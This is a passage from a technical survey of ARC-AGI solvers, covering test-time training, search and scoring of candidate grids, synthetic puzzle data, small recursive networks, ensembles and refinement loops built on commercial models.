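For *k* demonstrations, the first two steps give *k* × (*k* − 1)! = *k*! examples, so a task with two demonstrations gives only 2 and a task with four gives 24. Augmentation provides the rest, and in practice there are always enough because ten colours can be rearranged in about 3.6 million ways.

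All 288 examples still come from three pairs of grids. Augmentation adds the assumption that a valid task stays valid when its grids are rotated or its colours are swapped. If objects fall downwards in the original, they fall sideways in a rotated version, and the rotated demonstrations show this.

The solver then trains on these examples, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists mostly of large matrices of numbers, its weights. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* as it is and learns a correction to it:

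*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *B* is a tall, narrow matrix, *A* is a short, wide one, and their shared dimension *r* is called the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With *r* = 32, *B* and *A* together have 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 entries, or 1.6% as many. These small matrices form the adapter. Training them takes much less memory than training the whole model, and the original weights don't change.

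Finally, the adapted model gets all three demonstrations and the real test input, and predicts the output grid. The solver deletes the adapter and starts the next task from the original weights.

### What the retraining adds

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), Akyürek, Damani and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on synthetic tasks, then tested it on 80 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. For each of the 80 tasks, they trained a separate adapter on at most 250 practice examples.

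| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No training on the outputs of the remaining demonstrations | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Single input-output pairs instead of leave-one-out examples | 18 |
| No augmentation | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

Augmentation matters most. Without it, retraining gains 8 tasks instead of 24.

The leave-one-out format also makes a large difference. In the simpler version, the model learns to turn one input into one output without seeing any other demonstration. After augmentation, these pairs contradict each other, because objects fall down in one pair and sideways in another. A leave-one-out example avoids this because its demonstrations show which version of the rule applies. This probably accounts for much of the 11-task difference.

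Akyürek and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings on the same 80 tasks, which may inflate the full method's score, and a difference of three tasks could be due to chance. The main effect is too large for tuning or chance to explain. It also appeared with an 8-billion-parameter model on all 400 public evaluation tasks, where the score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. Some of that rise came from voting over several rotated versions of each task. Applying the same procedure to BARC's fine-tuned model gave a score of 53.0%, so the offline preparation still mattered.

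Retraining can also make a model much worse. In *Multi-Perspective Transformers in ARC-AGI-2 Challenge*, Talley, Adekunle and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 20 million parameters that solved 21.7% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks. After ten updates per task, it solved none. They blame overfitting to each task's few demonstrations. Something more basic may have gone wrong, because the same procedure cut the model's score on its own training tasks from 96.1% to 1.9%, and the model could no longer produce valid grids for nearly all of them.

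### The ARChitects: searching for likely grids

The ARChitects used Mistral-NeMo-Minitron, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They cut its vocabulary from more than 120,000 tokens to 64 and represented each grid cell as a single token. Ordinary vocabularies merge some neighbouring digits into one token, which makes a grid harder for the model to process. They then trained the model on RE-ARC for 98 hours using one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor. For each new task, they trained a rank-32 adapter for 64 steps, which took about 51 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

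On the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, the prepared model scored 18.3% without retraining and 44.5% with it. The full system scored 71.6% because it also generated more candidate grids and chose among them using the probability the model assigned to each one across rotated and recoloured versions of the task.

The ARChitects used a depth-first search to generate candidates. The model writes a grid one cell at a time and gives a probability for every possible next cell. The probability of a whole grid is the product of the probabilities of its cells. The search follows one continuation until the product falls below a threshold, then backs up and tries another.

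Suppose that the model is certain about every cell but two. For one of these it gives red 70% and blue 30%, and for the other it gives green 60% and black 40%, whatever the first cell is. There are four possible grids:

| First cell | Second cell | Probability of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | 42% |
| Red | Black | 28% |
| Blue | Green | 18% |
| Blue | Black | 12% |

With a threshold of 9%, the search finds all four. Four random samples would include the least likely one only about 40% of the time and would often repeat the most likely one. The list also stays short, because probabilities add up to at most 100%, so at most 11 grids can each have more than 9%.

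The search mainly saved time. It found the right grid for 76.0% of tasks in nine and a half hours, using 16 augmented versions of each task. Drawing four random samples per version found it for 77.3%, but took almost 40 hours and produced nearly twice as many candidates. The final scores were 71.6% with the search and 70.8% with random sampling.

The ARChitects' 2024 contest entry, which scored 53.5% on the private set, was less refined than the system in the paper. According to their account of the 2025 contest, it trained on several tasks at once and used a threshold of 17%. MindsAI scored higher, at 55.5%, but Chollet and colleagues note that it could not win a prize because it didn't publish its code. MindsAI used a similar method, pretraining a model from Salesforce's T5 series on synthetic data and the public evaluation set, then fine-tuning it on each private task.

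For ARC-AGI-2, the ARChitects improved the 2024 system by using more training data, retraining separately for each task, and making the search about 4.7 times faster. The faster search let them lower the threshold to 7%. By August 2025, the improved system had scored 16.94% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 set.

For their final entry, they switched to a masked diffusion model, which starts with every cell blank, fills them all in, and repeatedly revises the result. A model that writes a grid from left to right cannot go back and correct an early cell, which is a problem when the whole output has to fit together. The diffusion model needed a second model to predict the size of the output grid. The entry came second with 16.53% on the private set, ahead of MindsAI with 12.64%.

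### NVARC and puzzles made in advance

NVARC was a team of two NVIDIA employees, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget. Their system scored 24.03% on the private set at $0.20 per task. According to its code repository, the system had three main parts: a pipeline for generating puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' solver, and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a much smaller network described below. The solver used rank-256 adapters on a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 series, half the size of the ARChitects' model.

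Long chains of reasoning take too much time on Kaggle's hardware. According to NVIDIA, the team therefore moved the complex reasoning offline. Larger open-weight models broke puzzles down into concepts and combined the concepts into new puzzles. The team trained the small model on these new puzzles, so in the contest it only had to recognise patterns and adapt them to each new task.

The repository lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million augmented ones. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives a figure of 266,000 puzzles, which may include drafts the team later rejected.

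It is hard to say how much of NVARC's gain came from these puzzles, because there doesn't seem to be a published run of the same system without them. The closest comparison is with the ARChitects' improved system of August 2025, which used the same basic method but none of NVARC's puzzles. On the semi-private set, it scored 16.94% and NVARC scored 27.64%, a gap of 10.7 points. But the two systems also differed in the base model, the rank of the adapters and other details.

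The Tiny Recursive Model probably explains little of the gap. Nguyen and Trinh later ran NVARC's released 4-billion-parameter model without it and got 28.96% on average, slightly more than the full contest system. So the puzzles may add around ten points, but this estimate comes from two different systems and could easily be wrong by several points.

More synthetic data doesn't always help. Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 6,426 task generators, but their model did better after test-time training when they left these tasks out of its earlier training. Some of the generated tasks had no simple rule that a person could find. The ARChitects tried to build puzzles from imitation Atari game screens, but only about one in 50 to 100 was good enough, and a curated set of 150 improved results too little to justify continuing. In 2026, Nguyen and Trinh added almost 96,000 rule-based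 tasks to the training data for NVARC's model and saw no gain.

If NVARC's puzzles did help as much as the comparison suggests, their quality and resemblance to ARC-AGI-2 probably mattered as well as their number.

### Networks trained from scratch

The systems above start from language models that other companies trained on huge amounts of text, but some much smaller networks do surprisingly well without training on any text.

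The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from 2025, is a recurrent network with 27 million parameters. It applies the same layers repeatedly to its own intermediate results. It has two connected modules, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly, and its developers presented this hierarchy as the main idea. HRM receives one input grid and a label for the task, without the demonstrations, so it must learn the rule for each label during training. Its training data therefore includes the demonstrations of the tasks it will be tested on, so HRM's training is also a form of test-time training.

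In August 2025, ARC Prize published *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 set, but its hierarchy contributed little. When an ordinary transformer of the same size replaced the two modules, it scored nearly as well. The outer loop, in which the network repeatedly improves its previous result, contributed much more. Most of the score also came from training on the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks themselves, with only limited help from other tasks. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise attributes HRM's gains largely to recurrence.

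The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, fits this explanation well. It drops the hierarchy and uses a single network with 7 million parameters. TRM keeps a current answer and a separate block of working memory. In each of up to 16 steps, it updates the memory several times using the question, the current answer and the old memory, then uses the new memory to revise the answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and TRM won the first paper prize of 2025.

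A network that stores rules under task labels needs new training for every hidden task, and training it from scratch takes more compute than the contest allows. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) instead trains TRM on public tasks before the contest, then continues training on the hidden tasks' demonstrations during it. Trelis got its best ARC-AGI-2 score this way.

CompressARC, introduced in Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), uses the least preparation of these methods. For each task, it starts with a random network of 76,000 parameters and trains it on that task alone, with no dataset and no search through programs. It applies the minimum description length principle from the previous section, treating the network as the program. After training, the network produces a prediction for the missing output grid.

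CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reports that it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, 240 hidden tasks would take about 20 hours on four such cards, which exceeds Kaggle's 12-hour limit.

Training from scratch can be fast, though. Mithil Vakde reported a score of 44% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as TRM's, using 67 cents of computing. None of these small networks has come near NVARC's score on ARC-AGI-2 on its own.

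### Whether it is fair to train for ARC

All of the leading Kaggle systems in this section are tuned to ARC, starting long before they are given a hidden task. The ARChitects' model has a vocabulary of 64 tokens and can no longer write an English sentence. The augmentations rely on the developers' knowledge that an ARC rule still holds when the grids are rotated or recoloured. NVARC's model was trained on millions of puzzles that resemble those in the test.

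Chollet and colleagues write that it should not be possible to prepare for any ARC task in advance, because every task follows a different logic. But a large enough set of synthetic puzzles will include some that use the same concept as a hidden task, and the model then only has to recognise it. Franzen and colleagues call this "conceptual leakage". To limit it, they trained their model only on RE-ARC, which repeats the rules of the 400 official training tasks. The model scored 73.3% on ConceptARC, a separate collection of ARC-like tasks, so it had learned more than those rules.

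They dropped this restriction in 2025 and trained their entry on RE-ARC, ConceptARC, a large set of puzzles from BARC, and the official training and evaluation tasks of both ARC versions. The contest permits this, and a team that didn't do it would be at a disadvantage. *ARC-AGI 2025* (2025), a review of the research, notes that the organisers expect entrants to train on the public training set and that entrants can also train on the public evaluation set.

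The usual reply to the complaint about tuning is that the benchmark measures adaptation to new tasks, which is what test-time training does. The solver learns from the same few demonstrations a person would see, never from the hidden answers. Chollet and colleagues call test-time adaptation a necessary strategy and say all the top teams used it. The 2025 review compares it to program search, with the model's weights as the program.

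Three results on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set support this reply. The ARChitects' model scored 18.3% with preparation but no retraining, and 44.5% with both. CompressARC, which uses retraining but no preparation, scored 20%. The systems are too different for an exact comparison, but the scores suggest that memorised puzzles alone don't give a model a high score.

Test-time training also works outside ARC. Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly text-based reasoning tasks, without synthetic practice or geometric augmentation. It raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%. The gain was much smaller than on ARC, and the score on one task, evaluating Boolean expressions, fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

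The reply is convincing for the retraining step, but it doesn't settle how to count the preparation. In the experiment on 80 tasks, two-thirds of the gain from retraining disappeared without augmentation, so even the retraining depends heavily on knowledge the developers supplied. The score of the ARChitects' 2024 system also fell to 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which is hard to reconcile with a general ability to learn new rules. The format was the same and the system could retrain on every task, yet it failed on almost all of them until the ARChitects changed both the system and its training data.

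Test-time training is therefore legitimate in the contest, and on the narrow reading of Chollet's definition it is close to what he wanted to measure. On the wider reading, NVARC's puzzles count as experience, and its 24.03% is the result of a small model plus everything the team and its larger models prepared for it. The $0.20 per task excludes the cost of that preparation.

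## Combining many candidate answers into two

Program search and test-time training both tend to produce more candidate grids than the two a solver can submit for each test input. A search may find dozens of programs that fit the demonstrations, and a retrained model may give different answers to rotated or recoloured versions of the same task.

### Coverage and selection

The score of such a system is a product:

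score = coverage × selection rate

Coverage is again the share of tasks with the correct grid among the candidates, and the selection rate is the share of those tasks for which the solver submits that grid. Franzen and colleagues measured both on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks while varying the probability threshold of their depth-first search.

| Threshold | Candidates per task | Coverage | Selection rate | Score | Total running time |
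|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 | 73.5% | 95% | 70.0% | 14 hours |
| 9% | 9.3 | 76.0% | 94% | 71.6% | 21 hours |
| 0.5% | 84.7 | 83.5% | 86% | 71.8% | 135 hours |

Lowering the threshold from 9% to 0.5% added the right grid to the candidates for 30 more tasks, but the solver solved only about one more. The model had assigned these extra right answers a low probability in every version of the task it tried, so wrong grids usually ranked above them. The selection method was still good compared with chance, since two random picks from 85 grids would include the right one only about 2% of the time.

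Coverage is the proportion of tasks with at least one correct candidate answer. A real entry could match it only by selecting a correct candidate every time there was one.

### Voting

The simplest method is to count how many candidates produce each grid and submit the two most common grids. Suppose that 100 programs fit the demonstrations, 30 of them produce the correct grid, and the other 70 are spread over 40 different wrong grids. The correct grid can easily be the most common even though most of the programs are wrong, and with two attempts it only has to be among the top two.

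Voting fails when many candidates make the same mistake. If 45 programs produce one wrong grid, 35 produce another, and 20 produce the correct one, the correct grid comes third. ARC tasks are prone to this kind of error because many programs may share a wrong rule that fits every demonstration.

*Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu et al., 2024) reports that about 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations gave the wrong test output. About half of these came from tasks where most of the fitting programs were right, so a majority vote would have removed them. On the tasks that produced the other half, voting helps only if the wrong programs disagree with each other.

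Voting can also be used with a model that predicts grids directly. The solver rotates or recolours the task to make several versions, called views. It gets an answer for each view, undoes the change, and counts how often each grid comes up. Once the changes are undone, the correct answer is the same for every view, while the model's mistakes often differ. Franzen and colleagues explain that a model writing a grid cell by cell sometimes has to choose the first cells before it has computed the rest. Rotating the grid changes which cells come first.

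Counting votes discards information. A grid that the model produces in only one view gets one vote, even if the model would assign it nearly as high a probability in all the others.

### Product-of-experts scoring

The ARChitects' method checks every candidate in every view. For a task *p* and a candidate grid *s*, it computes

score(*s*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> log P(φ<sub>*j*</sub>(*s*) | φ<sub>*j*</sub>(*p*))

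Here φ<sub>*j*</sub> is one way of rotating, reflecting or recolouring the task and reordering its demonstrations, and P is the probability the model gives to the changed grid, given the changed task. The solver submits the two grids with the highest scores. The method is called a "product of experts" because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and each changed version of the task is treated as an expert.

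One very low probability is enough to sink a candidate. Suppose that there are three views and two candidates:

| Candidate | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 | Average | Product | Sum of logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 1% | 37% | 0.3% | −5.8 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% | −3.6 |

A has the higher average and the highest single probability, but B wins on the product because no view rules it out.

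Franzen and colleagues compared four ways of ranking the candidates from the 9% threshold. Ranking by each grid's highest probability gave a score of 63.5%, by the average 66.6%, by the lowest probability 68.8% and by the product 71.6%. The candidates were the same each time, so the eight-point range comes entirely from selection. The product also scored highest with all seven other search settings they tried.

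They also added the parts of the system one at a time. After test-time training, two samples from the model solved 44.5% of the tasks. Taking one sample from each of 16 views and submitting the two with the highest probability solved 62.5%. Ranking those 16 candidates by the product raised this to 67.6%, and generating candidates with the depth-first search raised it to 71.6%. So 27 of the system's 72 points came from pooling and searching one model's answers, with no further training. Most of that gain came from sampling across the 16 views, which improves coverage as well as selection.

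There is a theorem behind the method. Let *P* be the true distribution over answers and *P<sub>j</sub>* the model's distribution in view *j*. Take the geometric mean of the *m* views and divide by a constant *Z*, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and call the result *P̄*. Then

KL(*P* ‖ *P̄*) = (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> KL(*P* ‖ *P<sub>j</sub>*) + log *Z*

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. *Z* is at most 1, and equals 1 only if all the views agree. The combined distribution is therefore at least as close to the truth as the views are on average, and disagreement among the views makes the second term more negative.

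This guarantee is limited. The combination can still be worse than the best single view, and a smaller divergence doesn't ensure that the right grid is in the top two. A view in which the model performs very badly also loosens the bound by raising the average on the right-hand side.

Talley and colleagues ran into this last problem. Product-of-experts scoring hurt their small model almost as badly as retraining did, cutting its score to zero on the evaluation tasks and to 23.8% on its own training tasks. They had trained the model almost entirely on grids listed row by row, but the scoring also used views that list the cells column by column. These views added noise, and because the scores are multiplied, a low score from any one view can rule out a good answer.

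The method works best when wrong answers are easy to recognise. Franzen and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on Sudoku and solved 53% of 1,000 new puzzles. Whenever the correct solution was among the candidates, selecting by the product found it. An incorrect Sudoku solution breaks a known rule, which at least one view is likely to reveal, whereas an incorrect ARC grid may follow a different rule that also fits the demonstrations and so can look plausible in every view.

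### Two solvers and two attempts

Pooling different solvers can help more than pooling views of one model, but how much it helps depends on whether the solvers fail on the same tasks. Suppose solvers A and B each solve half of the tasks with a single answer.

| Their successes are | Both right | Exactly one right | Neither right | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
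| Independent | 25% | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| Disjoint | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is the union, the share of tasks that at least one of solvers A and B solves. Because ARC allows two attempts, the team can reach this score by submitting A's answer as one attempt and B's as the other, without having to choose between them.

With a third solver, the team can no longer always submit every answer. Suppose that C also solves half of the tasks, independently of A and B. The share of tasks that at least one solver gets right rises to 87.5%. If two solvers give the same grid, two attempts are still enough to submit every answer, but if all three grids differ, the team has to drop one.

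This calculation assumes that two wrong answers never match. At least two solvers are right on 50% of tasks, and the team gets all of those. On another 37.5%, exactly one solver is right and all three answers differ, so choosing two at random keeps the right one two-thirds of the time, which adds 25 points. The total is 75%, the same as A and B scored without C. C can add up to 12.5 points, but only if the team can tell right answers from wrong ones.

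Most solvers used both attempts to get their published scores. If two such solvers split the attempts equally, each loses the tasks it solved only with its second answer. The union of the tasks in their published results is therefore an upper limit on their combined score, because it counts up to four grids per test input instead of two.

### Programs and direct predictions

Induction and transduction are an obvious choice for such a pair. To test whether they solve different tasks even when everything else is equal, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same synthetic puzzles in two ways, once to write a Python program (induction) and once to output the grid directly (transduction). They used up to 400,000 puzzles, mostly generated by their BARC system, which started from 100 hand-written programs and later from 160.

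The two versions solved noticeably different tasks. To check whether this was only due to the networks' different random starting points, Li and colleagues trained many models of each kind. The tasks a model solved correlated strongly with those solved by other models of its kind, but not with those solved by the other kind. Programs did better at counting and combining several rules, while direct prediction did better at perceptual judgements, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or vertical.

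Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that the difference arises because a program can carry out a rule exactly, while a network only approximates it. For example, a correct counting loop works for any number of objects, but a network may have learned to count only the numbers in its training data. The theory fits the strengths of programs, but it came two years after the result it is meant to predict.

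Li and colleagues used a program's output if the program fit the demonstrations, and the direct prediction if no program did. This order makes sense because the solver can check only the program, while a direct prediction is always available.

These are their scores on the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, with two attempts:

| Training puzzles and extras | Programs | Direct prediction | Combined | Gain over the better one |
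|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, from GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% | 6.00 |
| 100,000, with descriptions by GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% | 7.72 |
| 200,000, test-time training | 30.50% | 29.75% | 43.25% | 12.75 |
| 400,000, test-time training and reranking | 38.00% | 43.00% | 56.75% | 13.75 |

Test-time training and reranking apply only to direct prediction. Reranking, which chooses the answer that is most likely across several views, raised the best direct-prediction model from 39.25% to 43.00%.

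The gains are large, but the two approaches are less complementary than the correlation result might suggest. In the last row, the two would together solve 64.7% of tasks if their successes were independent and 81% if they were disjoint. The actual figure is only 56.75%, probably because some tasks are easy for any solver. The two are complementary in the sense that they overlap less than two models of the same kind would.

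The fallback rule may also have made them fail some tasks. If a wrong program happens to fit the demonstrations, its answer replaces a direct prediction that might have been right. A solver with two attempts can reduce these failures by submitting both the program's answer and the direct prediction.

Under contest limits, program search added almost nothing to direct prediction. Li and colleagues cut their system down to a few hundred programs per task and dropped test-time training so that it could run on Kaggle. On the private set, direct prediction scored 18%, program search scored 4%, and the combination scored 19%, a gain of one task. Program search needs many samples, and on a fixed budget, generating them leaves less time for direct prediction.

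Akyürek and colleagues got a higher score, 61.9% on the public tasks, by combining their test-time training with both of Li and colleagues' models. With the direct-prediction model alone they scored 53.0%, so adding the program-writing model raised the score by about nine points. The combined system scored 47.5% when ARC Prize verified it on the semi-private set.

Combining induction and transduction was a good way to improve a solver in 2024, but teams could reach similar scores without it. The ARChitects' model only predicts grids and Berman's system only wrote Python programs, and both scored above 53%. Chollet and colleagues' conclusion from the 2024 results that only an ensemble of the two approaches could compete for the top score therefore seems too strong. They based it on the best single submissions of either kind reaching about 40%, but they had counted the ARChitects and Berman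 among those who combined the two.

A more recent combination joins two systems that differ more in method. Case and Danger combined AlexNot, their solver with no neural network, with NVARC's winning system from 2025. The combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, which Case and Danger take as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone.

AlexNot is convenient to combine with NVARC because it runs so quickly that NVARC keeps nearly all of its computing time. NVARC alone had scored 27.64% on the same hidden tasks, so the gain is 3.9 points, or between four and five tasks. Compared with the 28.96% that Nguyen and Trinh got on average from NVARC's model, the gain is only about three tasks, and some of that could be chance.

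If AlexNot did as well on the hidden tasks as on the public ones (13.33%), and its successes were independent of NVARC's, at least one of the two would solve about 37% of the hidden tasks. The pair may have scored lower because AlexNot does worse on hidden tasks, because the two solve many of the same tasks, or because NVARC lost some correct answers by sharing the attempts. The result supports Case and Danger's conclusion, but the effect is small.

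### The pooled Kaggle scores

ARC Prize has published ARC-AGI-1 scores for two much larger ensembles. All the 2020 entries combined solved 49% of the private set, and "a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle solutions" reached 81% by December 2024. People often quote these scores beside those of actual systems, so it matters whether anyone could have submitted the ensembles.

ARC Prize (2024), announcing that year's winners, defined the 49% as the share of private tasks that at least one team solved in 2020. The technical report by Chollet and colleagues uses the same definition in one place but elsewhere calls the figure an ensemble of all the entries, which makes it sound like a working system. Calculating the figure required comparing every team's answers with the correct ones. No entry could have done that, because it would have had to pick the right grid from all those answers without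 knowing the solution.

A much smaller ensemble gives a better idea of what was achievable. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction, writes in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the 2020 winner solved about 21% of the hidden tasks, while an ensemble of the top two methods solved 31%. A team could have submitted this ensemble, because two solvers can share the three attempts that the 2020 rules allowed.

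The 81% is harder to classify because its source, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), gives neither the number of solutions in the ensemble nor the method of choosing between their answers. It is probably another union. The best single entry of 2024 scored 55.5%, so a working ensemble would have had to gain more than 25 points, whereas the real combinations above gained between 1 and 14. A large ensemble would also have had to fit many solvers into the time limit for one. ARC Prize could have taken a vote among the submitted answers without looking at the solutions, but a vote that scored 81% would have been a major result, and one would expect a description of it.

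A press article, *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, misreported this figure. It said that many low-compute submissions had each scored above 81% on the private set, but none had.

The 2020 teams had all used some form of brute-force search, so ARC Prize inferred from the 49% figure that a large fraction of the tasks can be solved by that method and is of little use for measuring progress towards general intelligence.

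The union alone is weak evidence for this, because a union grows with the number of entries even if each entry is poor. If 200 independent entries each had a 0.5% chance of solving any given task, their average score would be 0.5% and their union would be 63%. Real entries aren't independent, and nobody gets an ARC grid right by pure luck, so the 2020 figure does show that some search found an answer to each of those tasks. But the teams wrote different languages. Merging two languages of 142 operations each would give 16 times as many four-step programs as either has alone, so a single search with every team's operations would have needed far more computation.

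ARC Prize was right that a large share of ARC-AGI-1 was open to brute force, and later results give this conclusion better support. Chollet and colleagues report that the best single entry based on brute-force search eventually scored 40%. The private set had not changed since 2019, so this score is on the same 100 tasks. One program that could run on Kaggle solved most of what all the 2020 teams had solved between them, although it drew on four more years of work on the benchmark. 40% is therefore a safer estimate of the share open to brute force than 49%.

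A union is a sensible measure for a test designer who wants to remove every task that any search can solve, but a poor one to compare with a model's score. ARC Prize makes that comparison in its post on o3, which says that language models had come nowhere near the "up to 50%" that brute-force enumeration achieved years earlier, and gives GPT-4o's score as 5%. It would be fairer to compare GPT-4o with Wind's solver, which scored 17% on the semi-private set. Brute force still scores higher, but by 12 points instead of about 45.

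## Refinement systems built on commercial models for ARC-AGI-2

By late 2025, the best commercial models could solve a third of the ARC-AGI-2 tasks by themselves, and outside developers began to build systems on top of them. These systems call a model through its API many times per task, check its output and send back corrections, without changing the model's weights. Berman's and Pang's systems had used Grok 4 in much the same way. In the last quarter of 2025, ARC Prize added a leaderboard category for such systems, "Model Refinements".

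These systems are easier to assess than the Kaggle entries because the base model usually has its own published score. If the system and the base model were scored on the same tasks, the difference between their scores is the gain from the harness.

### Poetiq's loop

Poetiq is an AI startup that released its ARC solver as open-source code. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes how it works on each task:

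1. The system prompts the model to write a program that solves the task.
2. It runs the program and checks the outputs against the demonstrations.
3. If there are errors, it feeds them back and the model revises the program.
4. It repeats this in several independent runs and pools their answers. According to Imbue's *Beating ARC-AGI-2 with Code Evolution* (2026), which presents a rival system, Poetiq chooses by consensus.

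In the task where a red object slides towards a blue one until they touch, the model's first program might always move red to the right. That works for the first demonstration, where blue is on the right. In the second demonstration the correct output is `. B R . . .`, but the program produces `. B . . . R`. Given both grids, the model can work out that the direction depends on where blue is.

ARC Prize tested Poetiq's system with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and published the result in December 2025. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31% at $0.81 per task, and that the system raised this to 54% at $31 per task. The gain is 23 points, or about 28 of the 120 semi-private tasks, at 38 times the cost.

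Poetiq also reported a comparable gain with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. Its accuracy was similar to the Gemini version's, but Opus had a higher baseline. ARC Prize (2025), in its review of that year's contest, reported that Opus alone scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. If the Opus version also reached 54%, it gained about 16 points, compared with 23 for the Gemini version.

Later in December, Poetiq reported 75% on the public evaluation set with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its X-High reasoning setting, for under $8 per task. ARC Prize had not verified this score by February 3, 2026, when the top verified score was 72.9%. GPT-5.2 X-High alone scored 52.9%, about 22 points lower, but on the semi-private set, which has different tasks. Poetiq said it had made no adjustments specific to GPT-5.2, although it had changed both the prompt and the code since its earlier results.

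### Three models and a judge that compares their reasoning

Poetiq's loop can't correct a wrong program that fits every demonstration, and if most runs make the same mistake, consensus will select the wrong answer. Land (2026) tried to fix this in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* by collecting varied answers and having a language model compare the reasoning behind them.

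The system generates up to 29 candidates per test input:

| Form | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Image | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Code | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |

For text candidates, the model receives the grids as comma-separated numbers and returns a grid. For image candidates, it also gets a picture of the task, which Land drew a little imprecisely because exact pictures gave worse results in early tests. For code candidates, the model writes a program, runs it and revises it. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system skips the rest.

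The judge is also GPT-5.2, with a different prompt. It receives the task and every candidate's answer, along with the reasoning trace, the text in which the model worked towards that answer. For a code candidate, the trace includes earlier drafts and the results of running them. The input is between 30,000 and 80,000 tokens long. The judge picks the two grids it considers most likely to be correct, and may also build a new grid from parts of several flawed answers. Three judges do this in parallel. Each gives its first choice two points and its second choice one, and the system submits the two grids with the most points.

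In one public task, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong grid, 8 agreed on another, and only one was right. All of them had found the same pattern to stamp onto the grid, but they differed on what happens at the edge, which the demonstrations don't settle. The judges used the two attempts to cover both possibilities.

Land's system scored 72.9% on the semi-private set at $38.99 per task, and 76.1% on the public set at $19.69. He had tuned it on the public tasks, which may explain part of the difference in scores. The semi-private run was also at a disadvantage because the code candidates could not run and revise their programs. ARC Prize protects hidden tasks by using OpenAI's no-retention mode, which disables tools.

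In the public run, at least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 test inputs, and the system solved 128. Submitting the two most common grids for each input would have solved 120. The judges' choices added seven, and a grid that a judge put together itself added one more. Judging took 13% of the cost.

A plain vote over the 29 candidates would have solved about 72% of the inputs. Most of the improvement over a single model came from producing many candidates, and the judges added about five percentage points. Land calls the method "anti-consistency" because it can pick a minority answer, but the judges sometimes follow a wrong majority. In one task, water flows downwards in every demonstration, and the test adds walls that block it. Some candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges chose the majority answer, which ignored the walls. On 17 inputs like this, the judges missed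 a correct answer that was among the candidates.

It is less clear whether the variety of models and forms mattered or just the number of attempts. Of the 130 inputs that got all 29 candidates, 7 were solved only by code candidates, 6 only by image candidates, and 2 only by text candidates, though text also had the fewest candidates. A complete run cost about $2,400, and Land did not run the system with one form or one model removed, or compare it with 29 attempts by GPT-5.2 in a single form. He also did not test whether the judges could do as well with the grids alone, without the reasoning traces.

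Land reports that passing hints from one attempt to the next made results worse because later attempts explored fewer ideas. This seems to conflict with Poetiq's results, but Land's code candidates also revise their own programs. Revision may therefore help within an attempt, as long as the attempts stay independent. Land observed the effect of hints during development, without a controlled comparison at equal compute.

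### Imbue's evolving programs

Imbue, an AI company, took some of its prompts from Poetiq but replaced consensus with an evolutionary search. For each task, the search starts from a program that returns the input unchanged. It repeatedly picks a program, with better ones more likely to be picked, and has a language model write a changed version. The prompt includes the program's outputs, with the wrong cells highlighted, and an instruction either to make a small correction or to try a completely different interpretation. In a quarter of cases, the model combines three programs. The search stops once two programs score well enough, or after 16 rounds.

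The scoring formula tries to deal with programs that fit the demonstrations but fail the test:

fitness = 0.90 × correctness + 0.07 × transfer + 0.03 × simplicity

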